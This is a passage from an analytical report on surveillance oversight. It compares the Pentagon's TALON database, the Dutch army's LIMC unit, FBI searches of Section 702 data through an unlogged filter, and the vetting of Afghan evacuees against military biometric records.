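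Part of the trouble was the software, Cornerstone, which CIFA had built to keep track of foreign visitors to military sites. The database could not identify which reports named US persons or which were due for review, and analysts had to ask the computer staff to edit or delete anything. Nothing in the system reflected the directive's limit on reuse, just as the sheriff's form in the invented pickup case had no box for the dust.

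Cornerstone involved very little automation. The Air Force loaded its reports with a transfer tool, but the Army and Navy entered theirs by hand, and the system did not score or rank anyone. CIFA improved it in April 2006 by adding a simple automatic reminder after 90 days.

The inspector general's defence of the protest reports is weaker than the finding on the law. Of the 263 reports, 157 described an event that had taken place, and 75 of those involved arrests, court appearances, violence, damage or police intervention. The auditors took this as proof that commanders needed the reports. But the 75 are 29% of all the protest reports, and people are more likely to report an event where something goes wrong. A commander's need to know about next week's protest doesn't justify CIFA still having the organisers' names two years later.

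The inspector general also found that the reports on a 2005 protest at the University of California, Santa Cruz, closely matched newspaper accounts. About 300 people had shut down a careers fair, and someone had slashed tyres on recruiters' cars. The match shows that the reports were accurate, but it also suggests that a commander could have learned much of this from the press. Two other reports, from Atlanta, cited the Santa Cruz protest to warn recruiters about a group that was planning weekly protests in that city, on the other side of the country.

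Northern Command, the military headquarters responsible for defending the United States itself, ran a second TALON database with more than 1,900 users at over 400 sites. It deleted all its TALON reports in November 2005, two weeks before the NBC broadcast, and had no archive, so the auditors could not tell whether it had met the 90-day limit. (The summary of the inspector general's report dates the deletion to June 2006, when the command shut the system down for lack of money.) While still investigating TALON, the inspector general's office asked the Air Force and the Joint Staff for $690,975 to switch the system back on, because bases had lost a quick way to warn each other.

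Northern Command's deletion protected the privacy of the people in its files, but it also destroyed the evidence needed to hold the command accountable for how it had treated them. CIFA removed its deleted reports from Cornerstone and saved them on compact discs held by its general counsel. This let the auditors do their work, but it also preserved the names of the people in the reports.

### Where the reports went next

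In March 2006 the Pentagon restricted TALON to possible international terrorism and put the reports under the rules for intelligence files. New reports fell from an average of 49 a month to seven. CIFA also started screening reports on arrival, and had rejected 607 by April 2007. That month James Clapper, the new head of Pentagon intelligence, recommended ending the programme, officially because the past year's results did not justify it, particularly given its image in Congress and the press. Guinane (2007), in *New DOD Official Recommends Cancellation of Program That Spied on Peace Groups*, quotes his earlier remark that the history of intelligence was full of abuses of civil liberties that were "well intended, but abuse nonetheless". The inspector general made no recommendations because the department was already changing the system.

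CIFA closed TALON on 17 September 2007. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD to Implement Interim Threat Reporting Procedures* (2007), the department kept a record copy of the data, and military offices were to send threat reports to the FBI's Guardian system until the Pentagon had a replacement. The Pentagon dissolved CIFA in 2008.

Closing TALON ended a military database in which reports on protesters had piled up unreviewed, but it did not stop soldiers and neighbours from reporting protesters. The reports now went to the FBI, which could investigate the people in them and was not bound by the military's 90-day limit. The Pentagon's inspector general could still ask what an Air Force office had sent, but could not examine what happened to a report in the FBI's files, because the FBI is part of the Justice Department, which has its own inspector general.

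### A false name at Fort Lewis

The 2006 rules covered what CIFA could store, but did not stop an Army office from collecting information on protesters itself. In March 2007, three months before the inspector general's report was published, John Towery, a civilian in the Army's force protection office at Fort Lewis, began using a false identity to befriend members of Port Militarization Resistance. The group tried to block shipments of military vehicles to Iraq and Afghanistan through ports in Washington State. Some members sat in front of convoys or chained themselves together across the road.

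The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* describes how Towery passed what he learned to his supervisor, Thomas Rudd, who wrote "Threat Assessments" about the group and sent the information to his superiors and the police in Tacoma and Olympia. Towery also got access to an email list run by the defence team in a criminal case over an earlier protest. The operation needed no software beyond email. Police who received an assessment got an Army office's judgement of a protest group, based on a source they could not question.

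Members of the group sued more than 20 people and agencies in 2010. Courthouse News quoted their claim that Towery had "influenced and directed" the Tacoma police's tactics. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed the claims against Towery and Rudd to continue in *Julianne Panagacos v. John Towery* (2012). During the case, Rudd admitted that his training on the Posse Comitatus Act was "very limited", according to *Challenge to Military Spying on Antiwar Activists Gains Support* by the National Lawyers Guild, which supported the plaintiffs.

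In 2014 District Judge Ronald Leighton ended the case without a trial, finding too little evidence to connect the defendants' conduct to any breach of the constitution. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Lawrence Hildes, told the Seattle newspaper The Stranger that the Army's own investigation had found breaches of its regulations and major violations of Posse Comitatus (*Federal Judge Dismisses Lawsuit in the Towery Case*, 2014). He also said the judge had admitted not reading everything the plaintiffs submitted. This is one side's account, and the appeals judges later refused to unseal confidential documents in the case.

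The Ninth Circuit's *Panagacos v. Towery* (2017) upheld the result. The Fourth Amendment protects against unreasonable searches, but American courts do not treat it as a search when an undercover agent hears what people choose to say in front of him, so at least some of Towery's spying could not have breached the amendment. On free speech, the plaintiffs had to show that a wish to deter their protests was a substantial motive for the spying, and the judges saw no evidence that it was. Under this test, an official who infiltrates a group to protect a convoy does not violate its members' free speech rights, even if they are frightened when they find out.

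The judges avoided the Posse Comitatus question. They held that even if a breach of the Act also breached the Fourth Amendment, the law had not clearly established this by 2007. Towery and Rudd therefore had qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless earlier law made clear that their conduct was unlawful. The ruling is not a precedent and leaves the question open, so another soldier or Army employee who did the same could raise the same defence. A prosecution under the Act itself is unlikely, given how few there have been.

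The plaintiffs' only gain from the appeal was that the judges cancelled an order making them pay the defendants' costs. Rudd's lawyer said his client had received harassing messages and death threats for years (Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit Boots Anti-War Group's Appeal*). In Bovens's terms, Rudd and Towery did explain their conduct to a forum, but the court never judged the most important issue, whether the Army should have been doing this work at all.

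### A Dutch unit in search of a legal basis

A Dutch commission, the Onderzoekscommissie LIMC, did answer that question about the country's army. Harm Brouwer, a former chair of the body that oversees the Dutch intelligence services, led its inquiry into the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC), an army unit active from March to November 2020. The commission published its findings in January 2023 as *Grondslag gezocht* ("Legal basis sought").

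The army had plans for such a unit before the pandemic. Since 2016 officers had been working on "information-driven operations", meaning the use of information both to understand a conflict and as a weapon in it. On 19 March 2020 the commander of the Dutch army ordered the creation of LIMC to give the army an overview of the COVID-19 crisis so that it could help civilian authorities. The next day the head of the army's support command, which was to run the unit, expanded its task to include supplying analyses for civilian decisions and serving as an experiment. LIMC issued its first report on 25 March.

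At first the unit counted infections and intensive-care beds. Soon its reports also covered demand at food banks, arson attacks on 5G masts and young people's compliance with the rules. From June it produced a separate weekly update on disinformation, including stories about 5G and Bill Gates, and sent out a special report on a planned demonstration in The Hague. Over eight months 151 people worked there and produced 87 reports. By late August the mailing list had 94 addresses, including those of the national police, several ministries and the NCTV, the national counterterrorism coordinator.

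The army had two arguments that LIMC's work was legal. The first was that LIMC was only helping the army to stay informed and prepared, which needs no special permission. The commission rejected this because LIMC sent its work to outsiders from the beginning and often wrote it to meet their needs. The commission also saw no obvious link between the army's readiness and stories about Bill Gates. The second argument was that a civilian authority would soon ask for help. Under the Dutch constitution the government has supreme authority over the armed forces, so they may assist civilian authorities at home only after the defence minister, or someone acting for the minister, has approved a formal request. The army explored possible requests from the NCTV, the police and the regional safety authorities, but none led to a formal request.

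The commission concluded that the Dutch army was allowed to set up the LIMC but not to let it collect data on citizens. The army had deployed itself inside the Netherlands for eight months, which would have been unlawful even if the LIMC had handled no personal data.

### Where the warnings stopped

Lawyers and officials in the army and the ministry raised the problem repeatedly in 2020.

| Date | Warning | What became of it |
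|---|---|---|
| February | A support command lawyer wrote that gathering and analysing open-source information needed the minister's approval | The warning went to the commander of the support command, which launched LIMC a month later |
| March | The ministry's legal director phoned the army commander, and they agreed to pause open-source work until the police asked for help | LIMC issued its first report that week and carried on |
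| July | An army lawyer told LIMC that its disinformation work had no legal basis | The support command's commander heard of it too, and the work continued |
| Early August | Policy and legal staff drafted a note to the minister | The legal director held it back because it offered no solutions |
| 19 August | Officials mentioned LIMC's legal status while briefing the minister on something else | They promised her a note and never sent it |
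| 26 August | Army officers and ministry officials met to discuss the problem | Nobody kept formal minutes, and accounts differ on whether they agreed to stop LIMC or only to shorten its mailing list |
| Late August | The head of policy suggested that the deputy chief of defence stop circulation inside the ministry as well, and that the minister be told | The deputy chief took no decision, and nobody wrote to the minister |

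The army shortened the mailing list, but three outside addresses still received reports in turn until the end. The unit kept working, and in September the support command asked to continue it for at least another year.

Several of these warnings went no further than people who had a reason to wait. The army's leaders wanted the unit, and ministry lawyers did not want to bring the minister a problem without an answer. It made matters worse that lawyers and policy officials who had objected were not on the mailing list for the reports, so for months they negotiated over work they believed had not yet begun. Some found out in July, when an official at another ministry passed a LIMC report to a colleague at the defence ministry. The commission praised the army's lawyers, some of them young, for repeating their objections despite strong pressure.

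The minister, Ank Bijleveld, acted only after publicity that her own ministry had partly arranged. In October she approved an interview with LIMC's commander for the newspaper *NRC Handelsblad*, which published its article on 15 November. The ministry responded that LIMC kept to the law, although senior officials already knew that it had no legal basis. The ministry's data-protection officer announced an investigation. On 26 November the army commander gave Bijleveld a presentation on LIMC that left out the legal concerns. She still ordered LIMC to stop gathering and analysing information from the next day.

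### One analyst and a monitoring tool

LIMC used more automation than TALON, though not much. A statistical model predicted a second wave of infections. For news and social media, one analyst used a commercial monitoring tool, which an army lawyer identified in an email as Meltwater. The analyst chose sources and entered search terms, and the tool collected news articles and comments from the Facebook pages of companies and organisations. It returned word clouds and "sentiment" results that classed reactions as positive, negative or neutral. These automated judgements were about the mood of a crowd, not about an individual. The commission's researchers found no sign that LIMC looked for particular people or kept profiles of them.

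The tool still processed personal data, because the comments came from named accounts, although the analyst never saw this happen. After a conversation with the army's privacy staff, LIMC wrongly believed that no personal data were involved. Nobody had written the advice down. The lawyers had not seen it, and the privacy staff had not seen the lawyers' warnings. Nobody saved the tool's data for forensic examination, so nobody can now establish how much personal data it processed, although the researchers think the amount was limited. The reports named 50 people, about twice each on average. They were ministers, other politicians, officials, researchers and people who had taken part in public debate.

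The researchers had no doubt that the minister was legally responsible for the personal data in the reports, but they could not settle how far LIMC was responsible for the data inside the tool. Dutch lawyers and officials still disagreed about who answers for this kind of monitoring, and the government had no clear rules on whether ministries should use it. This left a small accountability gap over a word cloud, and the same question would have arisen if a language model had summarised the same comments.

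In a March 2021 report, the data-protection officer described the personal data as "bycatch" (Ministerie van Defensie, 2021). The officer found that LIMC had no legal basis for processing the data, had not entered the work in the ministry's register and had not assessed the privacy risks beforehand. The ministry's own privacy overseer had planned a 2020 visit to the unit that supplied most of LIMC's staff, but the pandemic prevented it.

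### Consequences and new powers

The trade paper Computable reported that Bijleveld accepted the officer's criticism. In May 2021 she apologised to the people whose statements LIMC had collected. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, Salima Belhaj accused the ministry of launching a military operation on Dutch soil under the guise of an experiment. The house voted for her motion demanding an independent inquiry. When the ministry sent its own timeline instead, members insisted on an outside investigation, and the commission started work in July 2022. By then Bijleveld had resigned over the evacuation of Kabul.

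The army formally abolished LIMC in March 2022 and turned its remaining staff into a group that would prepare a successor. The commission did not recommend punishing anyone, but it said which officials should have stopped the unit and when, which is close to what Thompson asks of such inquiries. It had some sympathy for the army's decisions in the first months of the pandemic, but thought LIMC should have stopped by June. It found that by August the army's leaders, the deputy chief of defence and the head of policy should have halted the unit on the legal director's advice. It also blamed conflicts between army and ministry, the pressure of the crisis, and laws poorly suited to constant online interference by foreign states.

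On the last point, the commission wanted parliament to decide what the armed forces may do with information, without creating a third intelligence service. One of its experts, retired colonel Bart van den Bosch, outlined three options. Parliament could pass a law letting certain units process personal data during training. It could widen the exemption from data-protection law that already covers deployments, although the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, had said that such exemptions needed an act of parliament. Or soldiers could practise while on loan to the military intelligence service, under its stricter law.

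The defence-readiness bill (*Wet op de defensiegereedheid*), which the ministry opened to public consultation in 2025, would give the armed forces a legal basis for processing personal data while they prepare for operations. It would also exempt military training from some planning and environmental rules. Had such a law been in force in 2020, it might have removed the data-protection officer's main objection to LIMC. The commission's objection would have remained, because LIMC sent analyses of Dutch society to the police and ministries without an approved request from any of them. The bill also makes it more important to define "preparation", since the army used that word to defend LIMC. Much will depend on whether a unit may pass on what it collects in training, and on who outside the army checks that it follows the rules.

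### Two verdicts

The Dutch inquiries found LIMC unlawful, while the American inspector general found TALON lawful, even though LIMC had recorded less about individuals. LIMC's reports named 50 people, nearly all of them public figures. The deleted TALON reports alone identified 380 individuals, along with organisations and companies, and some were included because they had protested. The inspector general asked whether CIFA had gathered its reports for a permitted purpose, and protecting bases is a very broad one, whereas the Dutch commission asked whether anyone with authority had given the army the job of collecting this data.

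Journalists prompted official inquiries in both countries, although CIFA had started reviewing its files a few months before the NBC broadcast. The Dutch minister stopped LIMC within two weeks of the newspaper article. TALON lasted 21 months after the broadcast, partly because no one fully controlled it. CIFA kept the database but could not direct the people who added reports to it, and a 2006 Pentagon oversight review found that no single office could tell the Army, Navy and Air Force how to run the programme.

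The activities behind TALON and the LIMC continued after both were closed. American bases sent their reports to the FBI, and the Pentagon now buys data on Americans from brokers. The Dutch army kept a staff to plan another information centre. The Dutch commission gave officials a clearer idea of what to do differently than the American inspector general did, because it identified the posts where a warning should have led to a decision. The inspector general blamed the missed 90-day reviews on CIFA and its software, but did not say which official should have made sure they were done.

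## FBI searches of messages collected by the NSA: the filter that left no record

After the Pentagon closed TALON, its offices sent their threat reports to the FBI one at a time. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the FBI receives far more material from the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department. The NSA picks foreigners abroad as targets, and American phone, email and internet companies must hand over the targets' communications. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, reviews the categories of intelligence and the agencies' procedures once a year, but it does not rule on each target.

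The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the community site anoni.net. Agencies may not target Americans, but they also collect emails that Americans send to targets. The FBI receives messages only from targets relevant to one of its own full national security investigations. These were about 3% of all targets in 2025, or roughly 10,600, based on figures in the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog for privacy in counterterrorism.

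The FBI is a police force as well as an intelligence agency, and it would need a court order to tap an American's email. But once it holds the messages of foreigners who wrote to that American, an agent can search them for the American's address and read the results without a court order. This is known as a US person query, though critics call it a backdoor search. As in the TALON audit, a US person can be a company as well as a citizen or permanent resident, and the search term may even identify a piece of infrastructure.

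### What an agent has to show

Every query must pass a three-part test, which the court approves as part of the FBI's procedures. The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and keep the search narrow enough not to pull in much else. If a suspected foreign spy has been phoning an engineer in Chicago, an agent could probably justify searching for the engineer's number, but not for the names of everyone in the engineer's office.

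For years many agents did not apply the test. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) dates the problem to about 2016, when lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division began to find more and more searches that failed the test. These lawyers review the FBI's searches and report violations to the court. Many of the failed searches came from batch jobs, which run a long list of terms under a single justification. Agents searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court had already ruled in 2018 that the FBI's procedures, as agents carried them out, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

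Software caused some of these violations. The FBI's systems searched several databases at once and included the Section 702 messages unless the user opted out, so that agents would not miss a threat. As a result, many agents searched Americans' messages without meaning to. In 2021 the FBI changed the default so that users had to opt in. It also made agents write their own reasons for a search instead of picking one from a menu, after the court doubted that picking one amounted to stating facts.

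Congress put many of these fixes into law in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, and added new ones.

| Duty | How it works |
|---|---|
| Prior approval | A supervisor or lawyer must approve each US person query unless it could help avert a threat to life or serious injury. The FBI has allowed only lawyers to do this. |
| Approval of sensitive searches | The FBI's deputy director decides on searches about politicians, political organisations and the news media. An FBI lawyer decides on religious organisations and batch jobs. Political appointees may take no part. |
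| Written reasons | The agent records the facts that justify the search before running it. |
| Audit | The Justice Department reviews every search that the FBI labels a US person query within 180 days. |
| No searches for crime alone | Agents may not search only for evidence of a crime, with exceptions for threats to life and for legal duties to preserve or disclose evidence. |

As written, these rules are much stricter than any that applied to TALON or apply to fusion centres. The test limits the purpose of a query, the written reason and the log create an audit trail, and a named lawyer can refuse. But the controls apply only if the software treats what the agent is doing as a query.

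### From 3.4 million searches to 7,413

The FBI's figures for US person queries run from December to November.

| Twelve months to November | US person queries by the FBI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The table omits the best-known figure, up to 3.4 million searches for 2021, because the FBI has since changed how it counts. It used to count every search but now counts each search term once, however often agents run it. The change cut the 2021 total by more than a tenth and the 2022 total from about 200,000 to 119,383. In Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, critics of the programme point out that the newer number is closer to a count of the people searched for than of the searches.

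The year 2021 is also a poor baseline. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff found that one user ran nearly all of the 3.2 million searches in the first half of that year, in a few batch jobs that looked for possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat. In the second half, with the default reversed and lawyers approving the largest batches, the FBI ran 223,041. Comparing 3.4 million with 7,413 therefore sets a year dominated by one user's very unusual project against a normal year counted by a different method. From 2022 to 2025 the method stayed the same, and the number still fell by about 94%.

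That fall is only as reliable as the labels and logs behind it. In 2021 the National Security Division found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches, over 90% of which were for Americans whom agents had labelled as non-Americans. The FBI has since greatly improved its labelling, but its logs still left out an entire type of search.

### Choosing a name from a list

The FBI keeps most of its Section 702 messages in an ageing database that the DOJ Office of the Inspector General calls System 1. The database had an "advanced filter function". Suppose an agent is investigating an arms dealer in Cyprus whose email the FBI receives.

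1. The agent searches for the dealer's messages. The dealer is a foreigner abroad, so the agent needs no lawyer's approval.
2. In the filter, the agent picks the dealer's email address or the case number from a drop-down menu or a search bar.
3. The system lists the "participants", meaning people who have been in contact with the dealer. One is an accountant in Ohio.
4. The agent selects the accountant, and the screen shows the accountant's messages.

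If the agent had typed the accountant's address into the ordinary search box, System 1 would have logged the search and required a label for it, a lawyer's approval and a written reason. Choosing the same address from the list triggered none of these steps. Nobody at the FBI had treated the filter as a query, so the software had not been set up to record it as one.

Legally, a query is the use of one or more terms to retrieve messages, or data about them, that the agency has not yet processed to protect Americans' information. Choosing the accountant from a list meets this definition, just as typing the address does.

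This involved only a list of names, not AI. A language model that searched the same data for an agent would raise the same problem, because someone would have to decide which of its steps count as queries, and it could take many steps in a minute.

### Why nobody can check the earlier searches

The National Security Division's lawyers have no direct access to System 1. They sometimes watch agents use it during office reviews and training, and have found troublesome features over the years. They learned of the participants filter in about August 2024 and promptly told the court. They spent months studying it with the FBI's technical and legal staff before concluding that each use was a query. They sent the court an update in December and their final findings in early 2025.

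The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 on the Division's instructions. It then rebuilt the feature so that each use prompts the usual questions and leaves a record. Later that year the Division judged that the new version met the rules, and the FBI switched it back on.

Just Security's contributors call the delay inexplicable, since the filter plainly fitted the definition. They have a point. The Division eventually used its power to stop the filter, but agents apparently kept an unlogged tool for several months while the lawyers confirmed their answer. The FBI could have switched it off in August and restored it later, as it eventually did anyway. It is also unclear how long agents had used the filter before the lawyers noticed.

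The records that an auditor would need for the earlier period do not exist because System 1 never logged searches made with the filter, whereas the TALON reports existed until Northern Command deleted them. The Division could not establish how many times agents used the filter, which Americans they selected or why. It told the court that searches for Americans had probably taken place without approval or written reasons. It could not rule out searches about politicians or journalists, or searches purely for evidence of a crime, although it found no sign of either.

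The government's lawyers think most of the filtered searches would have passed the three-part test, because the filter only narrowed the results of an earlier search. The oversight board's staff conclude that the risk to privacy was probably minimal for the same reason. The argument is reasonable but limited, since our agent could have found the accountant's messages without a filter by scrolling through the dealer's mail.

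But Congress regulated US person queries even though they only pick out messages the government already holds. A name lets an agent go straight to one American among thousands of messages, and the facts that justify reading the dealer's mail may not justify singling out the accountant. Searching by name would make much more difference for a target with ten thousand correspondents than for one with ten, and without a log nobody knows which was typical.

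### What the compliance rate counts

The government's strongest evidence is the audit that the 2024 law requires. The National Security Division reviewed 9,089 US person queries from the year to 20 April 2025 and found that 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6%. The 9,089 includes repeated searches, so it does not match the yearly totals. Of the 127, 68 failed the three-part test. In 37 of those the agent mistyped something, in 13 the agent made the search broader than the approved version, and in 18 the agent lacked the facts to justify it. Another 49 passed the test but had no lawyer's approval, nearly half of them in the first two months of the new rule.

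The share of reviewed searches that failed the test fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and is now under 1%. This is a real improvement, even allowing for changes in what the lawyers reviewed. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the widespread misuse of a few years ago appears to be over, but added that one year is too short to show that the improvement will last. Between December 2023 and May 2024, one analyst's misunderstanding was enough to raise the FBI's overall error rate from about 1.6% to 5.3%.

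The 98.6% figure also depends on what the auditors could see. The inspector general relied on the Division's legal judgements and did not test any searches independently. The Division reviews every search the FBI labels as being for a US person, but only samples the rest. Among the roughly 11,000 searches it sampled, it found 66 mislabelled searches for Americans. One user following outdated guidance had run 37 of them.

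Searches through the old filter are missing from these figures. Suppose agents had used it to pick out Americans 1,000 times during the audited year. None of those searches would have had the required approval, and the compliance rate would drop to about 89%. The 1,000 is invented because nobody has the real figure. So Just Security's contributors are right that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are unknown. The rebuilt filter now logs its searches as queries, which might explain part of the 34% rise between those two years, but the FBI has not said whether it does.

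### The FBI's own auditors

Attorney General William Barr authorised an Office of Internal Auditing at the FBI in 2020, after the earlier violations. Since the 2024 law, the office has reviewed every US person query alongside the Justice Department's lawyers. The inspector general found its staff diligent and competent, but the unit that audits national security searches had only three employees and three contractors, and more than a dozen jobs were vacant. Candidates were waiting for background checks when the government froze civilian hiring in January 2025. The contract that supplies half the unit was due to end in 2026.

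The office has no lawyers of its own, and the National Security Division says the office lacks the expertise to decide alone which violations the government must report to the court. In March 2025 the office's staff learned that it would lose its assistant director and become part of the FBI's Inspection Division. The assistant director resigned the next month.

The Justice Department's duty to audit every US person query was due to end by 20 April 2026, or sooner if the attorney general certified that the FBI had its own process. The inspector general recommended that the Division continue its audits regardless, and that the FBI's auditors examine what the Division does not. The FBI replied that it would keep working with the Division to review every such query. The full audit may therefore now depend on that promise.

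Duplicate audits could not have caught the filter, because both teams work from the FBI's records of its searches and would not have found a search missing from them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff emphasise that three people now review each US person query, an approver beforehand and two auditors afterwards. But they review only the queries the FBI identifies, so none of them would have seen our agent select the accountant. If the FBI's small team does look for work that the lawyers aren't already doing, it could start by trying every menu in System 1 to see what leaves a record.

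The team has also had a contractor build the "Query Assistant", which the FBI planned to launch in August 2025. It rates an agent's draft search as having a low, medium or high risk of breaking the rules. One witness worried that agents would drop a proper search because of a bad score. The developers were also considering machine learning to help agents write their justifications for searches. That seems a step backwards, since the FBI gave up its menu of ready-made reasons so that agents would have to think about the facts.

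### Searches about politicians and journalists

The deputy director is the clearest example in this system of a named official who can refuse a request. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had declined several requests because of how the search would look or because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. Another witness remembered two or three refusals. Nobody could check these accounts because the FBI keeps records only of requests the deputy director approves.

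The inspector general asked the FBI to record every request and its outcome. The FBI refused, arguing that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The inspector general answered that a spreadsheet in the deputy director's office would be enough.

The FBI's position has become harder to defend since then. The number of sensitive searches, which include those about religious figures, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI told the oversight board's staff that it had not formally studied the increase, but suggested operational need and agents' growing familiarity with the rules as possible causes. Both are plausible, but the deputy director may also be approving a larger share of requests. A list of refusals would help to distinguish between these explanations.

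Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee. The law keeps political appointees out of these decisions, but the FBI's personnel office says that the director is its only political appointee and that Bongino's appointment followed the usual career process. He declined to be interviewed, and the inspector general did not try to compel him, mainly because he had been in the job for only a month of the period under review.

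### Do the audits deter proper searches?

Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses worried that the fall in searches has gone too far and that agents may miss threats. They attributed the fall to paperwork, repeated questions from two sets of auditors, and fear of punishment that some agents call "FISA jail". The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff take the concern seriously, and report that officials told them of several threats to life and infrastructure that US person queries helped to avert.

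The evidence that agents are holding back is thin. None of the witnesses who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, though they had heard of colleagues who were. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has studied the decline. Punishments are rarer than the nickname suggests. Between June 2023 and November 2024 the FBI ruled on more than 800 cases and found negligence in six. Those six agents lost access until they had retrained, and the FBI referred one other person for possible deliberate or reckless misconduct. The months of waiting for a ruling probably deter agents more than the ruling itself does.

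Justice Department officials passed on anecdotal reports that some agents now read through the messages by hand instead of searching them. An agent who scrolls through a target's mail needs no lawyer's approval, and may read dozens of people's messages to find one person's. If this is common, the rules have made some agents' work more intrusive as well as slower, and the intrusion may matter more.

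Critics want a judge to decide whether the FBI may search the data for an American. Just Security's contributors argue that a warrant requirement would remove most of the internal checks and the fear of discipline, since an agent with a weak case would risk nothing worse than a refusal. They cite a 2019 federal appeals court ruling that searching this data for an American is a separate Fourth Amendment event from collecting it. A lower court later ruled the searches in that case unconstitutional. In 2024 a warrant amendment failed in the House by a single vote, and bills such as the Government Surveillance Reform Act would bring the requirement back.

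The government's own figures now weaken its earlier argument that warrants would overwhelm the courts. Most proposals would let agents first check whether the American had been in contact with a target. Critics calculate that this check would remove 62% to 98% of applications, which would leave roughly 150 to 2,800 a year based on the 2025 total.

I think the critics have the better case on who should decide, but they overstate how much the filter strengthens it. A warrant rule would not have stopped our agent from selecting the accountant, because nobody had recognised the selection as a search. Judges, like auditors, depend on someone deciding which software features count as searches.

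### A lapsed law and an unpublished opinion

The 2024 act renewed Section 702 for two years, and the authority lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the collection continued. McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the law allows collection until the court's yearly approval runs out, and that companies must still comply. Some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge this in court, although people on all sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail. The court last gave its approval in March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that this approval lasts until 17 March 2027.

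The opinion that came with that approval, dated 17 March 2026, was still secret in early December. The court's 2025 opinion, dated 18 March, was released that year on 12 September. The deadline for releasing the 2026 opinion has passed. Senators have written a letter about the delay, and the privacy group EPIC has sued over it. The court considers the agencies' compliance record every year, so the public would probably learn from this opinion what the judges think of the rebuilt filter. Congress is being asked to renew the law while the opinion remains secret.

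The attorney general and the heads of national intelligence and the CIA sent Congress a joint letter in November, asking it to restore the law. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, names Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner among the senior Democrats who support them. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, says the plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office, and expects that the incoming Democratic majority would be more likely to reform the programme.

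More than 25 civil society groups wrote on 12 November to oppose adding the renewal to the bill without a proper debate, and to ask for a warrant requirement. Negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that the warrant requirement the groups want would protect only Americans. An agent could still search for a foreigner who had merely written to a target, without asking a judge or even an FBI lawyer.

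## Vetting Afghan evacuees with military records

During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, civilian agencies had days to decide which evacuees were safe to admit, but they could not search some of the information the US military had gathered on Afghans in twenty years of war. This was the opposite of the earlier failure, in which the FBI could too easily search messages that the NSA had collected for another purpose.

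*DHS Encountered Obstacles to Screen, Vet, and Inspect All Evacuees* (2022), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG), reports that more than 79,000 evacuees reached the United States between July 2021 and January 2022. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) paroled about 72,550 of them for two years. Parole is temporary permission to enter, which DHS can grant to people without a visa. Evacuees first stopped at sites that officials called lily pads, in countries such as Germany and Qatar. Staff there took fingerprints and face images from those aged 14 to 79 and recorded everyone's name and date of birth.

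### Which agency searched which database

Michael Roark, a deputy inspector general at the Pentagon, told the Senate that military staff had enrolled about two-thirds of the evacuees and US Customs and Border Protection the rest (Roark, 2026, *Statement of Michael J. Roark*). The two agencies used separate fingerprint databases, and several other bodies ran their own checks.

| Who checked | What they searched with | Where they searched |
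|---|---|---|
| Military staff | Fingerprints and face images | ABIS, the Defense Department's biometric database |
| CBP | Fingerprints and face images | IDENT, the DHS biometric database |
| The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center | Evacuees' matches in ABIS | ABIS and the military reports linked to it |
| National Counterterrorism Center, which combines US intelligence on terrorism | Names and other personal details, plus CBP's fingerprint results | Intelligence databases |
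| An FBI vetting unit | Names, birth dates and other personal details | Several government databases |
| The FBI's Threat Screening Center | Possible matches from other agencies | The terrorist watchlist, which police also query at traffic stops |

ABIS was especially important for vetting Afghans because it held fingerprints that troops had recovered from homemade bombs, along with debriefings and reports from operations. If an evacuee's prints matched any of those fingerprints, an Army analyst could read the reports behind the match and warn DHS. A DHS flow chart showed every evacuee's prints going to the military, DHS and FBI databases at the same time.

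### Records the screeners could not see

In February 2022 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the vetting had not used all of the military's data. For people CBP enrolled, the National Counterterrorism Center's vetting relied on a fingerprint check against IDENT, which at first lacked some of the data in ABIS. The Army's intelligence centre had also agreed with foreign partners not to share some ABIS data outside the Defense Department. The counterterrorism centre had no access to some battlefield reports or to the intelligence databases on the military's secret network.

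Suppose soldiers lifted a fingerprint from a roadside bomb in 2012, and the man who left the print reached Germany in 2021. If a soldier took his prints, ABIS might have linked him to the bomb, but if a CBP officer took them, a search of IDENT could have found nothing. The promise to foreign partners was a purpose limitation, and it worked as intended. The danger was that a "no match" result looked the same whether or not the search had included the print from the bomb.

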